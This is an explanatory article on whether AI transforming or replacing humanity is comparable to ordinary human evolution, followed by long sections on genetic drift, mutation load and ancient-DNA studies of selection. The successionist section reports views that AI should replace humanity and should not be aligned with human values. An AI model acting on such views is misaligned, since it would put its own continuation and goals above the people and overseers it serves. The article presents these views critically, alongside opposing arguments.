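# Long-run human evolution as a baseline for judging AI-driven change

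## What is the argument from humanity's long-run evolution?

The argument from long-run evolution is a line of reasoning about whether it would be bad for artificial intelligence (AI) to transform humanity or to take its place. It starts from biology. Every species changes over time, humans included, so the people of a million years from now would differ from the people of today even if nobody invented anything more. Some writers infer that drastic change through AI is less distinctively bad than it seems, or that attachment to the present human form is a mistake. In steps, the reasoning runs:

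1. Without any further technology, humanity will change greatly over a long enough time.
2. That change would not be a catastrophe.
3. Change through AI could be comparable to it in every way that matters morally.
4. So comparable change through AI would not be a catastrophe either.

Advocates rarely state premise 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Premise 1 is a biological claim that evidence can support or undermine. Premises 2 and 3 are moral judgements, so someone could accept the biology and still reject either of them.

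The argument compares AI-driven change with a baseline, which is what would happen without that change. A doctor judging a treatment similarly has to estimate how the illness would have gone without it. The baseline here is a future in which people keep having children and evolving but invent nothing new. Hardly anyone expects this future, and the argument uses it only for comparison.

### What biologists mean by evolution

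Evolution is change in the inherited make-up of a population over generations. A single person does not evolve. People carry genes, which are stretches of DNA that influence how a body grows and works, and many genes come in several variants. When one variant becomes more common in a population, the population has evolved, even if nobody can see a difference.

New variants come from mutations, which are changes in DNA that can arise when a cell copies it imperfectly. A mutation in an egg or sperm cell can pass to a child, who carries a variant that neither parent inherited. Most mutations make little or no difference to the child, but of the rest, far more are harmful than helpful.

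In natural selection, variants become more common because they help their carriers survive and have children. For example, a variant that protects children against malaria will tend to spread where malaria is common. Directional selection pushes a trait steadily one way, while stabilising selection removes extremes and so keeps a trait near its present average. Before modern medicine, for instance, very small and very large babies both died more often than those in between.

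Chance also changes how common a variant is, because luck affects who leaves offspring. This is called genetic drift. If only two people in a village carry a variant and a flood drowns both before they have children, the variant disappears from the village, whether or not it was useful. Luck can also make a variant more common, occasionally until every member of the population has it, which is called fixation.

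New harmful mutations keep arising while selection removes old ones, so every population carries some. The resulting loss of health or fitness (success in leaving descendants) is the population's mutation load. None of these processes has a goal. Selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, which may not be what people would choose for their descendants. This is one reason premise 2 needs its own argument.

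### Transformation and replacement

In transformation, later beings arise from present people or their children by continuous steps. In replacement, humans disappear and other beings, such as AIs, take their place. A lineage that evolves for a million years without dying out undergoes transformation, because every child is much like its parents and there is no day on which the old form ends.

AI could lead to either outcome. If people used it to redesign their children's genes a little in each generation, humanity would transform itself. If companies built machines that ran the world while the human population dwindled to nothing, the machines would replace humanity. Brain emulation, the speculative idea of scanning a brain and rebuilding it as software, is hard to classify because people disagree over whether the software would be a continuation of the person or only resemble them.

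The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, makes much the same distinction between a future in which people become posthumans, beings so altered that they no longer count as human, and one in which separately built AIs displace humanity like an invasive species on an island. Torres opposes both and doubts that the difference would help anyone who stayed as they were, predicting that posthumans would find ordinary people useless and a burden to keep. Others dispute this prediction. A writer in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, cites the Amish, whose way of life survives inside a far more powerful society that protects it.

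### Three versions of the argument

The numbered steps run together three lines of thought that can succeed or fail separately.

On the inevitability version, losing the present human form to AI is less bad because that form would disappear anyway, just as denting a car on its way to the scrapyard does less harm than denting a new one. This version depends on premise 1, the claim that people will change greatly in any case. It does not need premise 2, since someone could think the slow loss of the human form is a great pity and still hold that AI would take away little that would otherwise have lasted. But the car example is persuasive because the car is about to be scrapped, and it applies less well to a form that would otherwise last another hundred thousand years.

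On the parity version, anyone who accepts a change brought about by evolution should also accept an equal change brought about by AI. Parents who would be content to see the family bakery become a restaurant over three generations seem to have no grounds to object if their daughter converts it in a year. This version depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 could be false, because what matters is how someone would judge such an evolutionary change if it happened. The economist Robin Hanson argues along these lines about values, which also shift between generations. An opponent has to find a difference between evolutionary and AI-driven change, and might start from the fact that the daughter is part of the family, not a stranger who seized the shop.

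According to the impermanence version, the present human form is not worth preserving for its own sake because it is only a passing stage. Few parents, for example, would want to keep a child four years old forever. Philosophers call the value a thing has for its own sake "final value". The argument depends on premise 1, that the present form is a stage, and on an assumption missing from the numbered list, that nothing bound to end can have final value. That assumption is doubtful as a general rule, since people value concerts and summers that they know will end.

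### From Darwin to Stapledon

Premise 1 is as old as the theory of natural selection. In the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin inferred from the past that "not one living species will transmit its unaltered likeness to a distant futurity", and this includes humans. His next sentence, which is less familiar, says that very few living species will leave any descendants in the far future, because most past species died out without leaving any. The passage that supports premise 1 therefore also implies that extinction is the usual fate of a species, and that few species survive through gradually changing descendants.

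Few biologists now share Darwin's view that, because natural selection "works solely by and for the good of each being", bodies and minds will progress towards perfection. If he were right, premise 2 would be easy to accept. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described ways in which unguided evolution could eliminate much of what people care about.

Darwin also claimed that species have no hidden essence, which bears on the impermanence version of the argument. He held that species differ from well-marked varieties only because the intermediate forms linking varieties are still alive, while those that once linked species have died out. If so, "the human form" refers to part of a continuous lineage, and its boundaries are vague. That does not settle whether this part of the lineage has value, any more than it does for childhood, which also has vague boundaries.

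Machines have been part of thinking about evolution since Darwin's time. The idea that organisms are machines goes back further, to the philosophers Descartes and La Mettrie. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of how that idea met evolutionary theory, describes the young Darwin watching a demonstration of Charles Babbage's calculating engine at one of Babbage's soirées. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied evolutionary theory to machines in a newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", and suggested that people were creating their own successors.

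H. G. Wells described a far-future human in his essay "The Man of the Year Million." According to the bibliography at Telltale Books, it appeared in the Pall Mall Gazette on 6 November 1893 and inspired many science-fiction stories of the 1930s. Wells attributes the forecast to an imaginary professor, who reasons from trends of the day. Because people now live by their wits rather than their strength, their muscles, teeth and hair will dwindle while their brains and hands grow. Eventually their descendants will hop about on enormous hands, feed by swimming in a pool of nutritive fluid, and retreat underground as the planet cools. The essay is partly a joke about confident extrapolation. In another light piece of the 1890s, Wells imagined people shrinking inside their clothes, wigs and false teeth until only the machinery was left walking about.

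Past evolutionary growth is not enough to predict future growth, because a trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it. The Time article *Will We Keep Evolving* describes a tempting inference: our predecessors' brains were barely half the size of ours two million years ago, so brains should double in size again over the next two million. An article in The Conversation concludes that Wells's evolutionary models have failed, but it keeps the three outcomes he considered: humanity dies out, splits into several species, or changes. It puts the typical lifespan of a mammal species at a million years and the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000.

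In *Last and First Men* (1930), the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon follows eighteen successive human species across two billion years. Some evolve naturally, and others are made by their predecessors. The Third Men build the Fourth, giant brains that subjugate their makers and later design the Fifth. Stapledon calls all of them men, and a reader who accepts this has already accepted much of the parity version.

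### Who wants AI successors

Today the idea is held mainly by people whom journalists and critics call AI successionists. The reporter Sigal Samuel describes them in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) as believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. Many of them think it would be wrong to keep AI down, or even to align it with human values, and they accept that humans might go extinct as a result. In September 2025 Samuel attended their invitation-only symposium in New York, where the guests included staff from the leading AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel takes this as a sign that the view is no longer fringe, but people can attend without agreeing, and a private event cannot show how common an opinion is. Samuel also expects that most people would find the view repugnant.

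The organiser was Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts *The Trajectory*, a podcast about "what's after man". He calls the goal a "worthy successor", which he defines, in a statement quoted in a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". Vox reported that at the symposium he mocked the wish to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness and asked whether something else might carry it further.

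Faggella's case therefore has two parts. The first is the impermanence version of the argument, including his contempt for clinging to one stage of evolution. The second is the claim that AI would have more of what matters than people do. Evolution doesn't support the second claim, because whether a successor would be better than humanity doesn't depend on whether humans would otherwise change.

Some other well-known figures' views don't fit neatly into the three versions. Torres (2025), in a *Call for Abstracts* for a journal issue on the subject, quotes Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, as holding that "succession to AI is inevitable". Sutton claims that AI will take over no matter what anyone does, whereas the inevitability version rests on what evolution would do if AI never came. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, comes closer to the parity version when, in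 the same document, he calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. But he uses "evolution" in a different sense from biology, where it means changes within a population whose members descend from one another, as computers do not descend from people.

Page's view became famous through a 2015 quarrel with Elon Musk. Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). By October 2026 Musk was describing humanity as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Torres notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk's post to mean that AI should replace people. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism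 movement in 2022 to speed up technology, is blunter. He says the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Not everyone in these circles wants to replace humanity. Vox also found transhumanists at the New York event, who want to remake humanity with technology and hope to keep some version of it going. The investor Peter Thiel seems to share their view. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, said yes, and then called for people to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) examines the exchange.

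Critics have tried to explain why such ideas spread. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, interviewed in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), sees them as a symptom of loneliness and failing institutions, presented as enlightenment. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats contempt for "dumb apes", Faggella's phrase, as one of several ready-made ideas that make the prospect of replacement easier to bear. Both accounts may be right about the motives, but an argument can attract people for bad reasons and still be sound, so its premises still need testing.

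The argument's natural opponents are humanists, who in the broad sense give human beings and their flourishing a central place in ethics, whether or not they think biological form matters. Some humanists tie human worth to fixed traits. Samuel thinks this is a weak reply to the successionists because humans have always changed; farming diets, for example, reshaped their jaws. Other humanists care about what the author in The Conversation calls "the human project", an unbroken chain from palaeolithic ancestors to future selves. They would be content for their descendants to evolve into strange new forms but would still think AI successors go too far. According to the parity version of the argument, these two attitudes are inconsistent.

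## How far would mutation and drift alone change humanity?

The inevitability and impermanence versions of the argument both depend on premise 1, that people would change greatly without any new technology. Mutation and genetic drift are the easiest part of that claim to check with numbers, because they go on in much the same way in any environment. Forecasting natural selection would require guessing at future diseases, diets and customs.

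### How genetic drift works

People inherit two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent, so an island with ten inhabitants has 20 copies of a given gene. Suppose half are variant A and half are variant B, and the two work equally well. To imitate what happens when the islanders have children, put ten red marbles (A) and ten blue marbles (B) in a bag. Draw one, write down its colour, put it back, and do this 20 times. The 20 colours on the list represent the next generation's copies of the gene.

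They often will not split evenly. If the list has 12 reds and 8 blues, the next bag starts with 12 reds, and nothing pulls the number back towards 10. It rises and falls at random until one draw comes out all red or all blue. From then on, every islander carries the same variant unless a mutation creates a new one. With 20 marbles, the share of red typically shifts by about 11 percentage points in the first generation. With 20,000, it shifts by about a third of a point, so drift is much weaker in a large population.

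A new mutation starts as a single copy, and it has more than a one-in-three chance of disappearing in the first generation. Even a useful mutation usually disappears. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the biologist Alan Templeton considers a mutation whose carriers have 10% more children than average, which is a very large advantage. The first carrier may die young or never find a partner. Each child has only a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so in a family of three there is a one-in-eight chance that none inherits it. In a population of steady size, chance eliminates this mutation 82% of the time.

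### Why neutral change keeps pace with mutation

A neutral variant makes no difference to how many descendants its carriers leave. In the late 1960s the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that neutral variants become fixed at the same rate as mutation produces them, however large or small the population is. The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider one site in the DNA, meaning one position in the long string of chemical letters. A population of N people has 2N copies of it. If each copy has a chance u of mutating in a generation, the population gains 2N × u new mutations at that site per generation.
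2. In the distant future, every copy of the site will descend from just one of the 2N copies that exist today, because drift will have eliminated the other lines. Neutral copies all have the same chance of being that one, which is 1/2N. This is therefore the chance that a new neutral mutation becomes fixed.
3. The rate of fixation is the number of new mutations times the chance that each becomes fixed: 2N × u × 1/2N = u.

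The population size cancels out. A large population produces more mutations, but each one has a proportionally smaller chance of spreading to everybody.

### A million years of mutation

Geneticists measure the mutation rate, u, by reading the DNA of parents and children and looking for letters in the child that neither parent has. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) found 1.17 changed letters per 100 million in each generation of a single family of 28 people. In *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026) found 1.30 in 73 children from 42 families. At a rate of 1.25, which lies between the two, a population of 10,000 would get a new mutation at a given site about once in 4,000 generations, while eight billion people get about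 200 there in every generation.

The other input is the length of a generation. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, use 26 to 30 years, which has a midpoint of 28. At 28 years each, a million years contains about 36,000 generations. Multiplying that by the mutation rate of 1.25 per 100 million gives 0.045%, so mutation would alter about one letter in every 2,200 along a line of descent from someone alive today to someone living in a million years. Using the lower and higher values of both inputs changes the result only to between 0.039% and 0.05%.

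Selection removes some mutations before they can spread, which lowers the total by roughly 3%, based on figures in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025). But the total counts only changes to single letters, so it understates how much DNA changes. Porubsky and colleagues estimate that a child has between 98 and 206 new mutations, of which about 75 are changes to single letters. Most of the rest add or delete DNA, often in stretches where the same few letters repeat.

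For comparison, two living people differ at about 0.1% of DNA sites (Noyes and colleagues use about one in 1,200). Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2%, counting only single-letter differences in the stretches of DNA that can be lined up.

| Comparison | Sites that differ |
|---|---|
| A living person's DNA and the same line of descent a million years later | 0.045% |
| Two people alive today | 0.1% |
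| A person alive today and an unrelated person a million years from now | 0.145% |
| Two people a million years from now, in a large mixing population | 0.19% |
| A human and a chimpanzee | 1.2% |

The third row is the sum of the first two, because the future person descends from someone who already differs from any given person today. A million years of mutation adds less than the difference between two neighbours because the neighbours' differences are old. On these figures, their copies of a typical site last had a common ancestor about 1.1 million years ago, and mutations have been collecting on both lines since. A single line would need about 27 million years to collect as many changes as now separate humans from chimpanzees.

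These percentages are the share of DNA letters that differ, and most letters can change without any visible result. A descendant whose DNA differs from ours by an eighth as much as a chimpanzee's does would not look one-eighth chimpanzee. Much of what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees comes from a small share of the genetic differences, including those that natural selection favoured.

A neutral variant can still have visible effects, as long as they do not change how many descendants people leave. Traits can also change after selection on them has stopped. Templeton describes fossil evidence that selection on human teeth and jaws had become undetectable by 1.5 million years ago, probably because people were using tools and fire to prepare their food. Jaws kept shrinking relative to the head because brains were growing, and jaws and brains develop together. Jaws shrank faster than teeth,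 which is why so many people have crowded teeth.

### What population size and isolation change

Kimura's result gives the long-run rate at which mutations become fixed, but not how long each one takes. A new neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4N generations on average to do so, where N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong. N is usually well below the number of people alive.

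Matheson and colleagues use an effective population size of about 7,500 for human prehistory. At that size, fixation would take about 30,000 generations, or 840,000 years. The geneticist Michael Lynch, in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), puts today's effective size at about a billion. Fixation would then take four billion generations, or 112 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe.

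If humanity stays numerous and keeps mixing, hardly any of the mutations that arise from now on will be fixed within a million years. Drift would barely affect existing variants either. A variant that now makes up half of all copies of a gene would typically end up within a fraction of a percentage point of half. Every line of descent would still collect its 0.045%, but different lines would collect different changes, so individuals would vary more while almost no change would spread to everyone. But if the effective size fell to 10,000 and stayed there, drift would remove about five-sixths of today's variation in a million years, and new mutations would replace it.

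If long-distance travel ended and people on different continents stopped having children together, drift would also push each group in its own random direction. In a group with an effective size of 500, fixation takes about 2,000 generations, or 56,000 years, so many variants would become fixed within a million years. Two people from different groups would differ at about 0.19% of sites, the same as two people in one large mixing population. But members of a small group would closely resemble one another and share many of their differences from outsiders, which is how one species can begin to split into several.

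Templeton expects the opposite if present trends continue. More people travel and fewer marry relatives, so the modest genetic differences between populations should fade while individuals stay highly varied. If civilisation collapsed and humanity split into small groups, he would expect harmful variants that are now rare worldwide to become common in some places, and health to decline seriously. He also thinks some of those groups could evolve major new adaptations, because strong drift can produce combinations of genes in a small population that would be unlikely to arise in a large one.

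Neutral drift alone would therefore not make people unrecognisable in a million years. A change that large would have to come from natural selection, long isolation or the build-up of harmful mutations.

### How harmful mutations build up

In *Our load of mutations* (1950), the geneticist Hermann Muller compared harmful mutations to a company's delivery trucks, a comparison Maxwell retells in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*. If the company buys two trucks a year and each lasts three years, it will always have six. If the trucks start lasting longer, the fleet grows. Similarly, mutation adds harmful variants to a population and selection removes them, and their number settles where the two rates are equal. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance.

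Lynch gives u/s as the approximate frequency at which a harmful variant settles, where u is the rate at which mutation produces it and s is the fraction by which it lowers its carriers' fitness. A variant that arises once per 100 million copies and lowers its carriers' fitness by 1% will make up about one copy in a million. If medicine removes nine-tenths of the disadvantage, the variant will eventually become ten times as common, but it will take around 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, to get halfway to that level.

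Medicine helps carriers of harmful variants survive, so the variants accumulate. Muller feared they would eventually do so much damage that natural selection would return at full strength. He estimated that couples of his day conceived about three children on average, of whom 2.3 survived, and that doubling the mutation load would leave only 1.8, too few to replace their parents. He proposed deliberate control over who had children, which was eugenics, although he avoided the word. As Maxwell notes, a later critic pointed out that couples with birth control decide how many children to raise. A couple who want two and lose a pregnancy can try again, so a higher load need not shrink the population.

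### Estimates of the decline

Lynch revived Muller's concern with modern data. Lynch (2010) expected a substantial loss of fitness in industrialised societies over the next few centuries unless people found a new form of genetic intervention. In his 2016 article, he estimates the rate with a simple calculation. A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1% of them are harmful, each child has about one new harmful mutation. If a typical harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, fitness falls by 1% per generation. Less cautious assumptions from his earlier work give a decline of as much as 5%.

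Each of these inputs is uncertain. Lynch says the harmful share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and he takes the size of the effect largely from laboratory organisms. The 2015 article *Fitness Consequences of Advanced Ancestral Age over Three Generations in Humans* gives inputs from human data, counting only mutations that alter proteins. A child has about 0.54 of these, each reducing fitness by roughly 3% to 6% on average, which implies a decline of about 1.6% to 3%. The average reduction depends heavily on how many mutations do severe damage, and those are the mutations that selection is most likely to keep removing.

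Lynch's 1% also applies only if selection against these mutations stops completely, which he calls an extreme case. *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* (2018) describes most of the literature on the subject as editorials with rough calculations that leave out selection before birth. This omission is serious because only about 30% of conceptions result in a live birth, according to Harvard Medical School's *Damage Control*, which leaves a lot of room for selection that medical care has not relaxed.

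Maxwell's more basic objection is that fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but people who have it can now expect nearly as many children as anyone else if they have insulin, so the variants behind it hardly reduce fitness where insulin is available. A 1% fall in fitness also doesn't mean that people will run 1% slower or score 1% lower on intelligence tests. Lynch replies that cancer and psychiatric illness harm people regardless of how many children they have.

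Both points seem right. Relaxed selection need not reduce the number of descendants, but it would make people more dependent on treatment. Lynch calls this future "the great Planetary Hospital", a phrase he borrows from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In a rich society the effect would mainly be higher medical bills, but people would die if the treatment ever stopped.

The best direct evidence comes from mice. For *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (2024), Chebib, Jonas and colleagues bred 55 lines of laboratory mice for 21 generations, mating brothers with sisters whenever they could and choosing the parents at random to minimize selection. They also froze embryos at the start and later raised them alongside the descendants. Litters grew by 13.5% during the experiment, apparently because laboratory conditions improved, which hid the effect of mutation.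 Comparison with the mice from the frozen embryos suggested that mutations had made litters 3.6% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

That is a loss of about 0.22% per generation. Humans have a higher mutation rate, so the equivalent loss for them would be about 0.38% per generation, or 3% over 200 years. Chebib and colleagues think the true human figure is substantially lower, partly because inbreeding exaggerates the damage. Many harmful variants do little unless a person inherits two copies. In people of European ancestry, 2% of copies of the cystic fibrosis gene carry a disabling variant, according to a lecture at the University of Utah (2024), which implies that only about one child in 2,500 would inherit two disabled copies. Mating brothers with sisters makes inheriting two copies of a harmful variant far more common.

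The experiment's plausible results include no loss and go as high as 0.7% per generation in mice, which would mean about 1.2% in people. So Lynch's 1% remains possible, though it now looks high. The mice also lived in clean cages with plenty of food, and the same mutations might have harmed them more in the wild.

Henneberg and Rühli are far more alarmed. They calculate that genetic causes of childlessness affected about 5% of couples in 1900 and affect about 15% today, and that the figure will reach 100% around 2300. Their formula uses assumed values, including ten genes that each cause infertility when someone inherits two faulty copies. They acknowledge that direct evidence of a biological decline in fertility is equivocal. The 100% figure is also hard to believe because variants that prevent people from having children tend to die out, except where fertility treatment lets people pass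 them on.

None of these declines could continue for a million years. At 1% per generation, fitness would halve in about 1,900 years, and at 0.38% in about 5,100. Long before a million years had passed, either selection would resume or people would find another way to deal with the mutations. Species survive very long periods of mutation because selection also spreads helpful variants. Matheson and colleagues simulated 200,000 generations, in which about 56,000 harmful mutations and only about 6,400 helpful ones became fixed. The population still maintained its fitness because the average helpful mutation had about a hundred times as large an effect. Selection operated throughout the simulation, so the result is no reason to expect the same in a society where selection has stopped.

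### What it would take to keep the genome as it is

The human genome would change even if no one altered it. Natural selection has held back harmful mutations so far, but it works through early deaths and childlessness, which few people would want to bring back for that purpose. If every couple has two children, both drift and selection weaken. Researchers have given fruit flies equal family sizes to make harmful mutations accumulate, and Lynch reports that the flies' fitness fell by between 0.2% and 2% per generation.

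Screening could replace some of that selection. Lynch works through an example in which doctors test a fifth of the population for one harmful variant and prevent any copies they find from being passed on. The variant becomes about 21 times rarer, and 90% of that drop happens within 11 generations. If the testing stops, new mutations bring the variant back to its old level. Screening also does little against the many mutations whose individual effects are too small to detect.

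The remaining option is gene editing. Templeton doubts that genetic engineering will play a large part in human evolution, because the same gene can have very different effects in different people. In one study, the people with the most heart disease had high cholesterol and only the supposedly good variants of a gene linked to that disease. This is a strong objection to trying to improve people, but a weaker one to trying to keep the genome unchanged, because an editor could restore the letter that the parents had without knowing what each gene does. This would take a lot of work, since each embryo would need around a hundred corrections or more, and the next generation would have a hundred new mutations of its own.

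## What has natural selection been doing to people, and what is it doing now?

Mutation and drift change a large population slowly, so any major change in people would have to come mostly from natural selection. But some scientists think selection on humans has more or less ended.

### The claim that human evolution has stopped

Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, has argued since at least 2008 that human evolution is over in rich countries, at least for now. In *Is Human Evolution Over?*, Jones (2015) begins with child survival. Of every million people born in England and Wales in 1601, about 348,000 lived to 21, compared with 582,000 for 1801 and 990,000 for 2001. If hardly anyone dies young, genes that protect against early death no longer give their carriers much advantage.

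*Future Humans* (Owen, 2009) reports that the anthropologist Ian Tattersall gives a different reason: people are now too numerous and mobile for important new variants to become fixed. He may be right, but a population can evolve without any variant becoming fixed.

Jones compares natural selection to a two-part test in which people must first survive and then have children. Nearly everyone now passes the first part. He thinks the second has also lost most of its force, because family sizes have become more alike. Osama bin Laden's father had 22 wives and 53 children, which must have left other men with none, whereas people in western Europe now have about two children each.

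Biologists use a measure called the opportunity for selection to put an upper limit on how fast selection could work. They divide the variance in how many offspring people leave (the average squared distance from the mean) by the square of the mean. For survival alone, this simplifies to the number who die divided by the number who live. On Jones's figures, that ratio fell from 1.9 in 1601 to 0.01 in 2001, so the scope for selection through early deaths fell by more than 99%.

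Selection can still act through differences in how many children people have. If two women in a group of ten have no children, two have one, three have two, two have three and one has four, their average is 1.8. The opportunity for selection among them is 0.48, nearly 50 times what early deaths now contribute. Jones reports that the total opportunity halved in the Gambia within about 25 years, and that it is nine-tenths lower among middle-class Indians than among India's hill tribes. Even a reduction of nine-tenths leaves some room for evolution.

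Selection uses that room only if people with certain genes have more children than others. If family size were pure luck, the opportunity for selection would be large but nothing would evolve. When Jones made his claim in 2008, *If evolution grinds to a halt, we move on* (2008), an Oxford Uehiro Centre post, called it probably false, but there was little direct evidence either way. Since then, geneticists have learned to track selection over time using DNA from old bones and teeth.

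### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

The largest study of this kind is by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, including 10,016 for whom they reported new data, and compared them with 6,438 people from modern times.

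The main difficulty is migration. If brown-eyed farmers move into a valley of blue-eyed hunters, brown eyes become more common there even if they don't help anyone survive. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other, and used this to predict how common each variant should be in each group. They then checked whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. It would if a variant had become steadily more or less common, across all the places and periods they studied, by more than ancestry could explain.

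Akbari and colleagues also had to decide how strong a trend must be to count. The stronger a variant's trend, the more likely the variant was to influence some trait in living people, as one would expect if selection had acted on it. This likelihood levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants, and they set their threshold at the trend strength where it levelled off. Of 9.7 million variants, 479 independent ones passed, each with a probability above 99% of having been under directional selection. Earlier studies of ancient DNA had found 21 at most.

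The typical advantage or disadvantage was 0.86% per generation, or less than one extra child in a hundred. Small advantages add up over time. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, had a larger advantage than most and rose from almost 0% to about 20% of copies in 4,000 years. The variant for blood group B rose from almost 0% to about 10% in 6,000 years, and one that makes baldness more likely in men fell from about 50% to 20% in 7,000 years. Many of the variants affect the immune system. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that selection has made immune responses stronger over the past 10,000 years.

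Yet directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in the frequencies of genetic variants. Migration, drift and selection that kept changing direction account for nearly all the rest. Even 2% involves many variants, because so much of the genome was changing. Akbari and colleagues estimate at least 3,800 separate cases of directional selection, most of them too weak to identify individually.

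### Why selection rarely finishes what it starts

Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection must have changed over time. If selection this strong had acted in the same direction for tens of thousands of years, it would have fixed many variants in some populations and not in others. Geneticists have found only a handful of such differences, hardly more than drift would produce. About a third of the variants Akbari and colleagues identified are also so old that steady selection would have had time to fix them many times over.

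Akbari and colleagues found that selection sometimes changed direction. People with two copies of a variant in the gene TYK2 are very likely to become ill with tuberculosis. Yet between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago the variant spread from almost none to about 9% of copies of the gene, and it has since fallen to about 3%. They suggest that the variant protected people against some other disease, and that it declined once tuberculosis became the greater danger. They also found that the main genetic risk factor for multiple sclerosis became more common until about 2,000 years ago and then began to decline.

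Selection also seems to have become stronger after people took up farming. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, had argued in 2007 for a similar acceleration, using the DNA of living people. He attributes it to farming, which exposed people to new foods and diseases, and to population growth, because a population a hundred times larger produced a hundred times as many mutations, a few of which were useful. Farming was itself an invention, so a population that stopped inventing things might evolve more slowly than farmers did, at least once it had adapted to its existing way of life.

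### Shifts in predicted traits

Most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers combine these effects into a polygenic score, which predicts a person's trait from their DNA. To build one for height, they study many living people, estimate how many millimetres each variant adds or takes away, and add up the effects of the variants a person carries. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for ancient people and looked for steady trends over time.

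They report the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people vary. Roughly two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. For women's height, one standard deviation is about six or seven centimetres.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
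| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

The standard errors are all between 0.10 and 0.13, so none of these trends is likely to be a fluke. Several trends are about one standard deviation, enough to put the average person of one era in the top or bottom sixth of the other. But these are among the clearest trends that Akbari and colleagues found. They tested scores from 563 genetic studies, and only 44 showed a significant trend on all three statistical tests. Scores for height seemed to show a very strong trend, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry.

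The trends in schooling, income and intelligence scores are the easiest to misread. There were no schools or salaries for most of the period, so selection cannot have favoured long schooling or a high income. It must have acted on something else that the same variants influenced, which Akbari and colleagues could not identify. One candidate is metabolism, because the variants linked to more schooling today overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

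Hawks also cautions that researchers often do not know which variant affects a trait, so they use a neighbouring one that people usually inherit along with it. Ancient populations may not have inherited the two together, in which case the score is less informative about ancient people than about modern ones. Akbari and colleagues partly answered this kind of doubt by repeating the schooling analysis with effects estimated in East Asians, and then with effects estimated within families. The trend appeared both times, though the evidence from families was weaker. These results make it likely that selection changed how common these variants were, but they do not show how differently ancient people would have behaved as a result.

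The trend was also uneven. Most of the rise in the three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland the score for schooling has fallen over the past century.

### Evidence from other parts of the world

Researchers have far more ancient DNA from Europe than from anywhere else, partly because DNA survives better in cool climates. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) covers 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. It reports 31 clear cases of selection, of which 24 were in Europe, four in East Asia and three in the Americas. It reports none in South Asia or Africa, where the chance of detecting any was lowest.

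Their European total is much lower than Akbari's, mainly because they set a stricter threshold. Even in Europe, their method would detect only about half of the variants with a 2% advantage, and most of the variants Akbari and colleagues found had an advantage of less than 1%. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, a later paper by Barton, Rohland and others on Akbari's team, applies that team's method to 1,862 ancient people from the eastern end of the continent. It identified 40 variants under selection, according to Hawks.

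Selection has acted on many of the same genes on more than one continent. In both Europe and East Asia, for example, it favoured a version of the FADS1 gene that helps the body make certain fats, probably because people ate more plants and less meat once they took up farming. Selection on this gene stayed about equally strong over time in Europe but grew stronger in East Asia. Selection for the ability to digest milk as an adult, a textbook example of recent human evolution, was strong in Europe until about 100 generations ago and has since faded.

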